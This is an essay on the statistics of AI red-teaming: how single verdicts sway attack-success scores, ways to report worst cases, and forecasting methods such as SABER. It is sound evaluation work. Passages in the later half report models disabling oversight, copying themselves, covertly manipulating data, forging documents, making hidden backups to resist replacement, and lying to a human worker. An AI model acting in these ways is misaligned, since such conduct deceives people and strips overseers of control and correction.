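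These last two percentages equal 11/14 and 8/14. Anthropic's later cards describe a computer-use test with 14 scenarios and 200 attempts at each, so the earlier test was probably the same size. If it was, 78.6% means at least one attack succeeded in 11 of the 14 scenarios.

With 14 scenarios, one verdict can change the headline score by 1/14, or 7.1 percentage points. A false positive in one of the three unbroken scenarios would have raised the score from 78.6% to 85.7%. If one of the other 11 scenarios was counted as broken because of a single false positive, the correct score was 71.4%. Either error would have changed the average over all 2,800 attempts by 0.04 percentage points.

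The safeguards lowered the headline count of broken scenarios by three. Three wrong verdicts could account for that difference, but only if three scenarios had exactly one recorded success each. An average success rate of 17.8% implies about 498 successes, or an average of 45 per broken scenario, so several of those scenarios must have had far more than one. The number of successes in each scenario would show whether any of the 11 depended on a single trial.

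The successes were also concentrated in certain scenarios. If every scenario had a 17.8% chance of success per attempt, fewer than one in 100 would still be unbroken after 25 attempts, yet three of the 14 were unbroken after 200. An older Gray Swan benchmark showed something similar for Claude Opus 4.5. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every scenario had the same 4.7% chance per attempt, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. Extrapolating from the single-attempt rate would therefore have given a fair estimate of the risk after ten attempts but a poor one after 100.

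### When a few trials change the result

In Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a few successes changed the apparent effect of safeguards. Shade made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Adding safeguards to Mythos 5 lowered the share of successful attempts from 0.45% to 0.41%, or from 36 successes to about 33. But the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11, raising ASR@200 from 20% to 27.5%. By that measure alone, the safeguards seemed to make the model easier to attack.

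According to a footnote in the card, the rise came from scenarios that had no successes in 200 attempts without safeguards and one in 200 with them. Anthropic tested the difference and got a p-value of about 0.45, so a difference at least this large would be unsurprising if the safeguards had no effect. If the test compared scenarios only as broken or unbroken, that p-value is consistent with five scenarios gaining a success and two losing all of theirs. Nothing in the footnote suggests that the judge was wrong. When a score counts only whether a scenario has any successes, a rare real success can change it as much as a false one.

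In the computer-use test in Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5, 0.39% of attempts succeeded when the model worked without extended reasoning. With added probes that look for injected instructions, 0.43% succeeded, a difference of one success in 2,800 attempts. All the successes were in the same scenario, with or without the probes, so the extra one left ASR@200 at 1/14.

In the September card's computer-use test, which model looks safer depends on the counting rule. Two attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1, in different scenarios, and five succeeded against Opus 5, all in one scenario. Fable 5.1 therefore has the lower average (0.07% against 0.18%) but the higher ASR@200 (14.3% against 7.1%). If one of the two verdicts against Fable 5.1 were wrong, the models would tie on ASR@200. Anthropic concludes that the difference in attempt-level rates is not distinguishable from noise, and the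 same seems true of the scenario-level rates.

ASR@k is less sensitive when a red team estimates it from many more than *k* trials. Fable 5.1's score of 1.0% at 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark can't be a simple count of broken scenarios, because one scenario out of 37 would be 2.7%. The test had 7,124 runs, or about 193 per scenario, and five successes. If each success was in a different scenario, a random 15 of that scenario's 193 runs would include the success about 7.8% of the time. Five such scenarios out of 37 give an average of 1.05%, and the same calculation for ten attempts gives 0.70%. Both are close to the published figures.

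With this method, a false positive in a scenario with no other successes would add about 0.2 points to the score at 15 attempts. It would have added 2.7 points if Gray Swan had run only 15 trials per scenario and counted any success. The score still depends on very few verdicts, and removing one of the five successes would lower it by about a fifth.

### High scores that barely move

ASR@k has the opposite problem when most scenarios have many successes. Gray Swan built a stronger version of Shade and ran it on the same 40 coding scenarios, again with 200 attempts at each. For models using extended reasoning, the September card gives the results with and without probes.

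| Model | Attempts, no probes | Attempts, probes | Scenarios, no probes | Scenarios, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38/40 | 36/40 |
| Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40/40 | 40/40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 36/40 | 35/40 |

The probes cut the average success rate against Opus 5 by four fifths, but ASR@200 was 100% with and without them. An attacker with 200 tries would still have succeeded at least once in every scenario. Only the average shows that the probes would have made it much harder for an attacker who risked discovery on each try to succeed.

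One wrong verdict could hardly have affected the Opus 5 row. A false positive can't raise a score of 40/40, and with 18.21% of attempts succeeding, most scenarios probably had too many successes for one missed harm to matter. One trial has the most influence on ASR@k when many scenarios have no successes or exactly one, and such scenarios will become more common as models become harder to attack.

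Changing the attacker had a much larger effect than any single verdict could. Against Fable 5.1 without probes, the stronger version of Shade raised the average from 9.26% to 56.87%, and the number of broken scenarios from 31 to 38.

Changes to the system under test also affect the results. Using the original version of Shade in both cases, the July card reported 13 broken scenarios out of 40 for Opus 5, and the September card reported 27. By September the test included a safeguard that sends certain requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which answered 57% of the Opus 5 requests that received a valid response. This is probably the main reason for the increase. Without knowing about the safeguard, a reader comparing the two cards would think that Opus 5 had become much more vulnerable in a few weeks.

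Gray Swan also found an error in its earlier runs. Tests labelled as running without extended reasoning had left it on for the Claude 5 models because the default had changed. After the correction, the computer-use score for Sonnet 5 with probes and no extended reasoning was 4 out of 14 scenarios, compared with 7 in the July card. Some of that change may be chance, but neither an average nor a maximum would have revealed the mislabelled setting.

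### What an average leaves out about persistence

OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra include two 8.5% figures that measure different things. On the Gray Swan benchmark, 8.5% is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. In a separate post, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, which leaves an average failure rate of 8.5% over all requests. If each request were attempted ten times independently, the share with at least one success could be anywhere from 8.5% to 59%, depending on how the failures to refuse are spread over the requests. OpenAI would need to publish results for each request to narrow this range.

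Even when the number of attempts is known, the share of prompts that failed at least once can be very uncertain. In Anthropic's test of malicious coding requests, Mythos 5.1 received each of 61 prompts ten times and refused 90.3% of the time, so about 59 of the 610 runs did not end in a refusal. Those runs could have come from as few as six prompts or as many as 59, which means that anywhere from 10% to 97% of prompts could have failed at least once in ten runs. Anthropic could calculate the exact share from the runs it already has.

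Averages close to 100% can also be too reassuring. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of the indirect prompt injections in an internal test, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. Successful attacks therefore fell from about one in 27 attempts to one in 476. But if attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker would still have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and an 88% chance in 1,000. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* makes the related point that the predecessor's figures measure successful attempts in a test, not the probability of a real breach.

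Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* also describes measuring an average attack success rate. Automated attackers repeatedly refine a malicious email, and the researchers then measure the success rate over a varied set of cases. An attack succeeds if the AI agent follows the email's instructions and discloses sensitive information. The refinement makes the attacks stronger, but the rate still doesn't give the chance of at least one success in a stated number of attempts.

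### Missing counts and changing judges

Without the number of trials, a reader can't calculate how much one verdict changes a reported rate. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on difficult workplace tasks, with and without a policy telling the model when to ask for the user's approval. The policy reduced unauthorized transactions from 6.8% to 4.3%, but service disruptions rose from 0.0% to 0.3%.

The card gives no counts for these percentages. A result that rounds to 0.3% needs at least 286 runs. With about 300 runs, it would be a single disruption, so one wrong verdict could explain the whole increase. With 3,000 runs, it would be about nine disruptions, too many for one wrong verdict to explain.

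The 95% intervals for OpenAI's fixed jailbreak prompts are useful, but an ordinary interval for a refusal rate accounts for chance variation in the results, not for a judge that keeps misreading a certain kind of answer or an attacker who tries again. An attacker program that OpenAI had not used to generate training data wrote half of the prompts in each of these tests, so the scores are less likely to reflect only defenses against familiar attacks.

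Anthropic usually gives the number of scenarios and attempts, which makes its scores easier to check. Its prompt-injection tables have no intervals, and according to their captions, the highlighting of the best scores ignores the margin of error. The browser test has the clearest verification because it uses a checking program. Anthropic also confirmed by hand that all the successful attacks were in low-severity scenarios. For the Shade tests, the card has no explanation of how Gray Swan decided that an attack had succeeded.

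Updates to a test can change an old model's score even when the model stays the same. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 refused 95.24% of the malicious coding requests. In July it reported 89.42%, and the test again had 61 malicious prompts, each run ten times. The difference is about 35 verdicts. Anthropic attributes such differences to updates in the evaluation but does not give the cause of this one. In the June card, it says that it changed the judge from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and warns that this may have affected comparisons with earlier cards.

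### How rare maxima and ranges are

None of the ten headline results in the table is a range, and none is a maximum over the whole test. The figures with a ± sign elsewhere in Anthropic's cards, such as 90% (± 5%) for one election-safety test, are estimates with a margin of error, not the lowest and highest scores.

Developers can turn severity scores into averages too. Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, used a judge that rated each transcript from 1 to 10 for signs that the model had recognised a test and changed its behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the share of transcripts rated 6 or higher as 43% for Mythos 5.2 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. The maximum rating would probably have been near the top of the scale for both models, hiding the difference. One misrated transcript has little effect on such a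 share unless there are few transcripts.

The clearest maximum in these reports is stated in words. Anthropic reports in its September card that it found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1, so the worst confirmed jailbreak was below that level. One confirmed critical jailbreak would make this statement false, however many other attacks had failed. The report that every successful browser attack was in a low-severity scenario is similar, since one success in a more severe scenario would have made it false.

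Short summaries may omit rates. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol without giving a success rate or a number of attempts. The full card, but not the overview, states that one of the tests behind this claim allows repeated attempts and another uses a fixed set of prompts.

The midrange's weakness therefore affects fewer published scores than readers might expect from the phrase "worst-case red-team result". Only the severity statements behave like a maximum over a whole campaign, where one verdict can determine the result.

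Extreme results also affect these scores before the final trials begin, because red teams often select attacks that have already worked. Gray Swan chose 1,804 attacks for the benchmark in Anthropic's September card, favoring those that succeeded against several models. Anthropic left out models that had been targets in the competitions that produced the attacks, since attacks tailored to a model make its score look worse. The published averages therefore describe performance against deliberately difficult attacks, so they aren't failure rates for ordinary use.

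## What a single success proves

One genuine success would disprove Anthropic's statement about critical-severity jailbreaks, or any claim of the form "nobody can make this model do X". It shows that the model can be made to do X, but a claim about the rate, such as "the model does X once in 1,000 attempts", needs much more evidence.

### When one trial should decide

Suppose a red team runs 1,000 trials. In 999 of them the model refuses (severity 0), and in one it causes a real catastrophe (severity 10). The median is 0. A trimmed mean, which discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest scores before averaging, is also 0, even if it discards only 1% at each end. The ordinary mean is 0.01, the same as if ten trials had ended in trivial lapses of severity 1. Only the maximum shows the catastrophe. Statisticians trim data because extreme values are often errors, but this one is real, and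 trimming would discard the red team's most important finding.

A rare success matters most when nobody can undo the harm. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) compare two coding agents that both fail a task, one because of a minor syntax error and the other because it deletes a branch of a code repository. Both get the same pass-or-fail score. They argue that for safety work, an evaluator may need only "a small number of identified incidents". If the incident is rare, such as an agent deleting a database, people can check every flagged case by hand, so the greater danger is that the search misses one.

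Rare successes also matter when an attacker can retry cheaply. An attack that works 0.1% of the time takes 1,000 attempts on average to succeed, which would cost $10 at a cent per attempt. This assumes the attacker can recognise a success and the developer doesn't react to the failures. If the developer closes an account after 50 failed attacks, the attacker has only about a 5% chance of succeeding with each account, so the attack's success rate matters again.

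### Rates, comparisons and trends

One success in 1,000 trials gives a measured rate of 0.1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 40,000 to one in 180. That interval assumes that the team fixed the number of trials in advance and didn't single out this campaign because it had a success. If a report describes the success without the number of trials, readers can't estimate a rate.

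A single success is also a poor basis for comparing models. If attacks succeed in 0.1% of trials against each of two models, and each model gets 1,000 trials, there is a 47% chance that exactly one model will have at least one successful attack against it. The results would then suggest that attackers can break only one of the models, although the two are equally vulnerable.

A well-known set of existence claims came from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. In December 2024 it published tests of scheming, meaning that a model covertly pursues goals that conflict with those of its developers or users. Its tables listed a model as showing a behavior if it did so in at least one run. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) gives rates from Apollo's tests of OpenAI's models. Apollo told the models to pursue a particular goal strongly, except in the last column, where o1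 had a goal but no instruction to pursue it strongly.

| Behavior | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | o1, no push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled oversight | 0% | 4% | 5% | 1% |
| Tried to copy itself elsewhere | 0% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Covertly manipulated data | 0% | 26% | 19% | 6% |

Under the at-least-one-run rule, o1-preview and o1 both get a "yes" for every behavior, whether the rate is 2% or 26%. Removing the push cut o1's data manipulation by about two thirds, but the answer would still be "yes". GPT-4o gets a "no" throughout, which doesn't prove it could never do these things. OpenAI cautions that Apollo designed the scenarios to test for scheming, so they may not represent typical use.

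Apollo Research's *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025) describes the original conclusion from those tests as an "existence proof". Any non-zero rate meant that the model was capable of basic reasoning about scheming, and Apollo still thinks this was correct. But the paper doesn't conclude that a model with a rate of 0.7 is more capable of scheming than one with a rate of 0.3. The whole difference could come from how inclined each model is to scheme when it can (its propensity), so even an accurate rate can be the wrong evidence for a claim about capability.

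In the 2025 tests, more capable models schemed more often on average, though on some tasks they schemed significantly less than older models. A table of yeses and noes shows such a trend poorly, because a model that already has a "yes" can't get a stronger one. It can also hide improvements. When Apollo compared an early version of Claude Opus 4 with the released version, the scheming rate without a push had roughly halved, but both versions would get a "yes" on any task where each schemed at least once.

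In one transcript that influenced Apollo's advice to Anthropic, an early version of Opus 4 forged a legal commitment, made hidden backups and wrote a script intended to keep restoring its preferred settings after it was replaced. Apollo cited such behavior, along with the model's high scheming rates, in advising against deploying that version. It also noted that the plan would probably have failed even in the simple test environment, because the model had set up a scheduled task incorrectly. The transcript is good evidence that the model could devise such a plan, but much weaker evidence that it could carry one out.

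### The criticism of anecdotes

*Lessons from a Chimp*, by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2025), argues that research on scheming relies too heavily on striking examples. It compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, but her trainers had a huge number of signs to choose from and no estimate of how often an apt combination would come up by chance.

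They also consider the defence that anecdotes are a reasonable way to study worst cases. They reply that anecdotes can draw attention to a risk, but that a single event may be random variation. A tennis player who calls an opponent's good serve out may be cheating or mistaken, and only a pattern over many points can show which. They recommend that researchers who describe an example also report how often the behavior occurred and in what circumstances.

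This is right about propensity. To show that a model *tends* to scheme, researchers need a rate and a comparison with conditions that don't encourage scheming. *Propensity Inference* (2026) later attempted this systematically by measuring how twelve features of a situation affected misaligned behavior. It found more unsanctioned actions when the model faced threats or conflicting goals.

The criticism has less force against a claim about capability when the behavior is too complex to be an accident. A model won't break into a well-defended network by chance, the way anyone can make one bad line call. The criticism has even less force when a red team is testing a universal claim, such as "the model always follows its safety rules". A random violation still disproves the claim, and any harm it causes is just as bad.

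Summerfield and colleagues also argue that capability is less concerning without propensity, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. This argument is reassuring about scheming but not about jailbreaks, because a jailbreaker also tells the model what to do.

I find Summerfield and colleagues more convincing when they argue that researchers shouldn't accept weaker evidence of scheming because the consequences could be catastrophic. The importance of a claim doesn't make the evidence for it any better, though it can affect how much evidence people should require before acting. The two camps may also be closer than they seem. Two of Summerfield's co-authors and Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn co-wrote the paper by Kirgis and colleagues, which accepts a few incidents as sufficient for some safety purposes.

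### Measuring the evidence in one result

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how much one result should change a reader's beliefs. Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, used the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Suppose that a model gives harmful outputs at either a higher rate *p* or a safer rate *s*. For *n* independent trials, the ratios for one harmful output and for none are

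$$\Lambda_1=\frac{n\,p\,(1-p)^{n-1}}{n\,s\,(1-s)^{n-1}}, \qquad \Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p}{1-s}\right)^{n}$$

In a test of 520 prompts, neither one harmful output nor a clean result is strong evidence for choosing between rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. One harmful output is 1.54 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower, and a clean result is 0.77 times as likely. The absolute value of the base-2 logarithm of each likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. The harmful output provides 0.625 bits and the clean result 0.375. A reader who initially thought the two rates equally likely should give the higher rate a 61% chance after one harmful output, or 44% after a clean result.

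The balance changes at higher rates. The table keeps the 520 prompts and makes the safer rate half the higher one.

| Higher rate | Clean result | One harmful output | Rate favored by the harmful output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.038 bits | 0.963 bits | Higher |
| 0.1% | 0.375 bits | 0.625 bits | Higher |
| 0.5% | 1.882 bits | 0.879 bits | Safer |
| 1% | 3.779 bits | 2.772 bits | Safer |

A clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful output when the rate is above about 0.13%. Above about 0.27%, a single harmful output even favors the safer hypothesis. The red team would expect about five harmful outputs if the rate were 1%, and between two and three if it were 0.5%, so finding only one fits the lower rate better.

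At very low rates, one harmful output carries close to one bit of evidence for a given rate over half that rate, because doubling a tiny rate roughly doubles the chance of seeing one. If the higher rate is still 0.1% but the safer one is one in a million, the same output carries about 9.2 bits. If the safer hypothesis is that the model *never* gives such an output, one genuine example rules it out.

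In practice a success may not be genuine, so Kaur treats claims about capability separately. If a procedure produces a false positive with probability ε, a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 1/ε. When ε is 1%, that is a factor of 100, or 6.6 bits. Kaur warns against comparing this with the 0.375 bits from the clean result, although it is about 18 times as large, because the first figure concerns capability and the second concerns a rate.

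ε must cover the whole procedure, not just one trial. The earlier judge misreads one harmless response in 1,000, so over 1,000 trials ε is 63% and 1/ε is only about 1.6, unless somebody reviews the flagged response. The formula also assumes that the procedure would certainly succeed against a capable model. If it would succeed only half the time, the factor is half as large.

A success can also be poor evidence that one model is less safe than another. If an attack has a 90% chance of working on an unsafe model and an 85% chance of working on an acceptably safe one, a success multiplies the odds that the tested model is unsafe by only 1.06. With a 10% chance against the safe model, the factor would be 9. Kaur concludes that we can learn little about an attack's value as a test from its success rate against unsafe models unless we also know how often it works on safe ones.

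All these calculations assume that the trials are approximately independent. Benchmarks often contain groups of similar prompts, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. If the prompts come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, a standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9. The 520 prompts then count as about 274, and the clean result provides about 0.2 bits instead of 0.375. In an adaptive attack, where each message depends on the previous replies, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial.

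Kaur's analysis also separates the strength of evidence from the stakes. Suppose that deploying an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. A developer should then deploy only if the odds that the model is unsafe are no higher than 1 to 100. If the odds were 1 to 130 before the test, one harmful output with a likelihood ratio of 1.54 would raise them to about 1 to 84. This weak evidence is enough to justify waiting, without anyone exaggerating it.

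### Rerunning and rereading

A red team that gets a surprising success will often try the same attack again. If the attack works 20% of the time, twenty reruns have a 98.8% chance of producing at least one more success. If it works 0.1% of the time, they have only a 2% chance.

Twenty failures in a row are good evidence that the success rate isn't 20%, but they don't show that the original success was an error. Twenty failures would be certain if the success was a one-off recording error and 98% likely if it was real with a 0.1% success rate, so they do almost nothing to distinguish the two explanations. The team would need about 3,000 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing such a rare success again.

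Reruns that reproduce a result can also mislead. The LessWrong post *scheming evals mislead in both directions* describes a test in which OpenAI's o1 scored +0.40. A positive score meant that a model misbehaved more when it believed nobody was watching. The researchers nearly reran the test to confirm the result, but read the transcripts first. They found that each affected run started with an output file containing an empty list. The scoring program checked this file before the model had written anything, found items missing and recorded a covert violation.

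One violation at any turn marked the whole run as a violation, which is a worst-case summary within a single run. Of 712 affected runs, 676 were false positives, and o1's corrected score was zero. Rerunning the test would have repeated the error and made the result look more reliable.

Reading the records can reveal faults in the test itself. Kirgis and colleagues reviewed τ-Bench Airline, a customer-service test scored by the share of tasks that an agent completes in all five attempts. One failed attempt loses the task, so the score is as sensitive to a single failure as ASR@k is to a single success. They found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks. Excluding those tasks raised the average score of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports another case, in which researchers finished evaluating an agent and then found, through log analysis, that its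 instructions contained actual benchmark examples.

Ape-language research lost credibility in a similar way. The psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed video recordings of his chimpanzee, Nim, and noticed that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. More sessions with the same trainers would probably have produced more prompted signs.

Sometimes the event happened, but the full record changes what it means. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4 described the model trying to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and deceiving the worker by claiming to be blind. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model, which couldn't browse. The prompts and transcript aren't public, so outsiders can't check whether the researcher also encouraged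 the lie. The story may be good evidence that GPT-4 could write a deceptive message, but it is poor evidence that the model would plan one on its own.

A proper review needs more than the final response. Kirgis and colleagues recommend saving the judge's input, scoring instructions and decision, as well as everything the agent received and did. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) suggest reading transcripts with extreme scores, and successful runs with suspiciously few steps, because the model may have found an unintended shortcut. Their example is AgentHarm, a safety test in which error messages displayed a file path containing the word "benchmark". The model could have inferred from the path that it was in a test, and researchers noticed this only later.

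Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading a few records closely is more useful than running more trials. That seems right for checking whether a success was real, but reading one transcript can't show how often the success would happen. Dubois and colleagues also caution that exploring transcripts doesn't provide rigorous evidence unless researchers analyze many of them systematically. Saved records can help with frequency too if a team searches them for other examples, as Anthropic's outside partner did after Fable 5.1's sandbox escape.

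## Ways to report the tail without depending on one trial

The simplest way to keep one wrong verdict from setting a worst-case score is to report a high score other than the highest. Making the *m*-th largest score arbitrarily large requires replacing *m* scores, so the second-largest can withstand one false positive and the third-largest can withstand two. The table uses the ten severity scores from earlier (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3) and changes one of the 3s to a 10.

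| Summary | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Largest score | 3 | 10 |
| Second-largest score | 3 | 3 |
| Third-largest score | 2 | 2 |
| Midrange | 1.5 | 5 |
| Trimmed midrange | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The trimmed midrange drops the lowest and highest scores, then averages the lowest and highest of those that remain.

One error can still have a small effect. If one of the 0s became the 10 instead, both 3s would move down a place and the third-largest score would rise from 2 to 3. But a single false score can never raise the *m*-th largest score above the original (*m* − 1)-th largest.

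The drawback is that a real 10 would disappear from the report just as a false one would. If each trial has a one-in-1,000 chance of a judged success, real or false, 1,000 trials have a 63% chance of producing at least one, 26% of at least two and 8% of at least three. A team that reported only after two successes would therefore miss a real failure this rare 74% of the time, instead of 37%.

A fixed *m* also gives less protection as the campaign grows. In 10,000 trials, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000 would almost certainly produce at least two false successes. To keep the same protection, *m* has to grow with the number of trials, as it does with a quantile.

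### Quantiles and the mean of the worst tenth

The 99.5th percentile is the smallest score that at least 99.5% of trials don't exceed. It is the sixth-largest score in 1,000 trials and the 51st-largest in 10,000.

Suppose a model's responses have a severity of 0 in 90% of trials, 3 in 9%, 7 in 0.9% and 10 in 0.1%. Its true 99.5th percentile is 7. The sample percentile would also be 7 in about 93% of campaigns with 1,000 trials, while the maximum would be 10 in 63% of campaigns and usually 7 in the rest. With 10,000 trials, the percentile would still be 7, but the maximum would almost always be 10.

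High quantiles need large samples. With 100 trials, the 99.5th percentile is the maximum. A quantile also doesn't measure how bad the results above it are. If this model's rarest responses had a severity of 7 instead of 10, its 99.5th percentile would be the same.

The mean of the worst tenth does take those responses into account. For 1,000 trials, it is the average of the 100 highest scores, so one false 10 can raise it by at most 0.1. For the hypothetical model, it would be about 3.4 in the long run. With ten trials, however, the worst tenth is a single trial, so its mean is again the maximum. If at least 90% of the responses score 0, as refusals do, the mean of the worst tenth is ten times the ordinary mean and provides no additional information.

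OpenAI (2024) used a similar measure, goodness@0.1, in the system card for o1. It is the model's average safety against the most effective 10% of jailbreak techniques for each prompt in the StrongREJECT benchmark. The average is over techniques, not repeated trials of one technique. If a team tried 30 techniques once each on a prompt and none worked, one false positive would lower the prompt's score from 100% to 67%, while a score based only on the most effective technique would fall to zero.

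OpenAI no longer seems to report the metric in its main jailbreak results. The *o3 and o4 mini system card* reports the same benchmark as a plain rate of "not unsafe" outputs. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI instead reports two jailbreak measures, a refusal rate and a worst-case defender success rate.

### Estimating ASR@k from more than k trials

If a red team runs exactly *k* trials at a goal, a single success changes that goal's result from 0 to 1. Running more trials than *k* makes the result less abrupt. Suppose the team runs *n* trials, of which *c* succeed, and then draws *k* of them at random. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ possible draws, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of them contain no successes. The share of draws with at least one success is therefore

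$$\widehat{\text{ASR@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The team calculates this for each goal and averages the results. If the trials at a goal are independent and equally likely to succeed, the estimate is unbiased, because any *k* of the *n* trials are statistically equivalent to a campaign of *k* trials. Chen and colleagues proposed the formula in 2021 to estimate how often at least one of *k* programs written by an AI model would work.

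With one success, the formula simplifies:

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-1}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} = 1-\frac{n-k}{n} = \frac{k}{n}$$

Running 5*k* trials per goal instead of *k* therefore cuts the effect of a lone success on that goal's estimate from 1 to 0.2. Further successes at the same goal add less and less, so no single verdict can change the estimate by more than *k*/*n*. If Anthropic had run 50 attempts instead of ten at each of the 110 scenarios in its browser test, one verdict could have moved ASR@10 by at most 0.18 percentage points instead of 0.91.

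A shortcut is to substitute the observed success rate, *c*/*n*, for *p* in the earlier formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The table compares the two estimates of ASR@10 for one goal with 50 trials.

| Successes in 50 trials | Estimate from random draws | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% |
| 2 | 36% | 34% |
| 5 | 69% | 65% |
| 10 | 92% | 89% |

The shortcut gives estimates that are too low on average. The chance of at least one success rises more and more slowly as *p* increases, so overestimating *p* raises the estimate less than underestimating *p* by the same amount lowers it.

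The extra trials also make the estimate less variable. If an attack succeeds 1% of the time, the true ASR@10 is 9.6%. The standard deviation of the estimate for one goal is about 29 percentage points with ten trials and 13 with 50. The same trials provide ASR@*k* for every *k* up to *n*, so a team can publish the whole curve. OpenAI published a curve over the number of attempts for GPT-6 Astra's multi-turn jailbreak tests.

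Running more trials reduces the influence of any one verdict but doesn't correct a judge's repeated errors. If the judge has a false-positive rate of 1%, the expected estimate of ASR@10 for a harmless model is 9.6%, whether the team runs ten trials per goal or 10,000. The formula also requires at least *k* trials per goal, so estimating ASR@1000 would take at least 1,000 trials for each one.

### Extrapolating with SABER

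Feng and colleagues designed a method called SABER to predict ASR@*N* from far fewer than *N* trials, using the pattern of success rates across goals. After *n* trials at each goal, they count the successes and fit a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The fitted curve describes how many goals are easy, hard or nearly impossible. They fit it directly to the counts to account for the noise in success rates observed over few trials.

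If the true success rates follow a Beta distribution, the share of goals that remain unbroken shrinks roughly in proportion to *N* raised to the power −α. The preferred version of SABER starts from the measured ASR@*n* and extends it:

$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1-\left(1-\text{ASR@}n\right)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose 25% of goals are unbroken after 100 trials and α is 0.37, the value the researchers fitted for random text alterations against GPT-4.1-mini. Going from 100 trials to 1,000 multiplies the unbroken share by 10 to the power −0.37, or 0.43. About 11% of goals would remain unbroken, so ASR@1000 would be about 89%.

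For the trained attack model that started ahead of those random alterations, α was only 0.16, so the same increase in trials would leave 69% of the unbroken goals intact. That difference explains why the random alterations overtook it. (Feng and colleagues write at one point that a small α means fast growth, but their formula implies the opposite.)

They tested SABER on 12 combinations of three attacks, two models and two judges, using the same 159 harmful requests each time. For each request they ran 10,000 trials to establish the true ASR@1000, then gave SABER a random 100 of those trials. They compared it with the shortcut above, which treats any request with no successes in 100 trials as permanently safe.

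The abstract and results table give SABER's average error as 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the shortcut. The introduction gives 1.25 for SABER, but the 12 errors in the table average 1.66, so 1.66 is the better figure. The largest error was about 6 points. Nine of the 12 predictions were too low, which is the more dangerous direction for a safety estimate.

SABER can also predict how many trials an attacker would need to reach a given success rate. In three examples with a target of 95%, it predicted 466, 382 and 197 trials when the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. This number may be easier to interpret than a maximum because it relates directly to an attacker's costs.

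The predictions depend on the Beta curve holding beyond the range of the data. The fit passed the researchers' statistical checks in nine of the 12 combinations. Where it failed, too many goals tended to have success rates near 0% or 100%. A Beta distribution has no goals with a success rate of exactly zero, so SABER's predicted ASR@*N* approaches 100% as *N* grows. If a fifth of goals are unbreakable, the real figure can't exceed 80%. Feng and colleagues describe an extension with a separate group of unbreakable goals, but 100 failed attempts aren't enough to tell an impossible goal from one that takes 100,000 tries.

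A false positive also affects the forecast. With 159 goals, one false positive at an otherwise unbroken goal raises ASR@100 by 0.63 points. In the example above, that would add about 0.27 points to the predicted ASR@1000, not counting any change in α. Repeated judge errors matter more, because SABER predicts the judge's verdicts rather than the model's actual behavior. For random alterations against Llama-3.1-8B, the "true" ASR@1000 was 97.6% under one judge and 88.0% under the other, a gap almost six times SABER's average error.

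### Forecasting from the ten highest probabilities

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast a different kind of maximum, how dangerous the most dangerous prompt will be among the many that people send after a model's release. A small test may miss that prompt.

They measure each test prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behavior. The researchers then convert each probability *p* into a score,

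$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maxima, gives reasons to expect a roughly straight line at the top end. They fit that line, extend it to the rarer prompts of a larger deployment and convert the result back to a probability.

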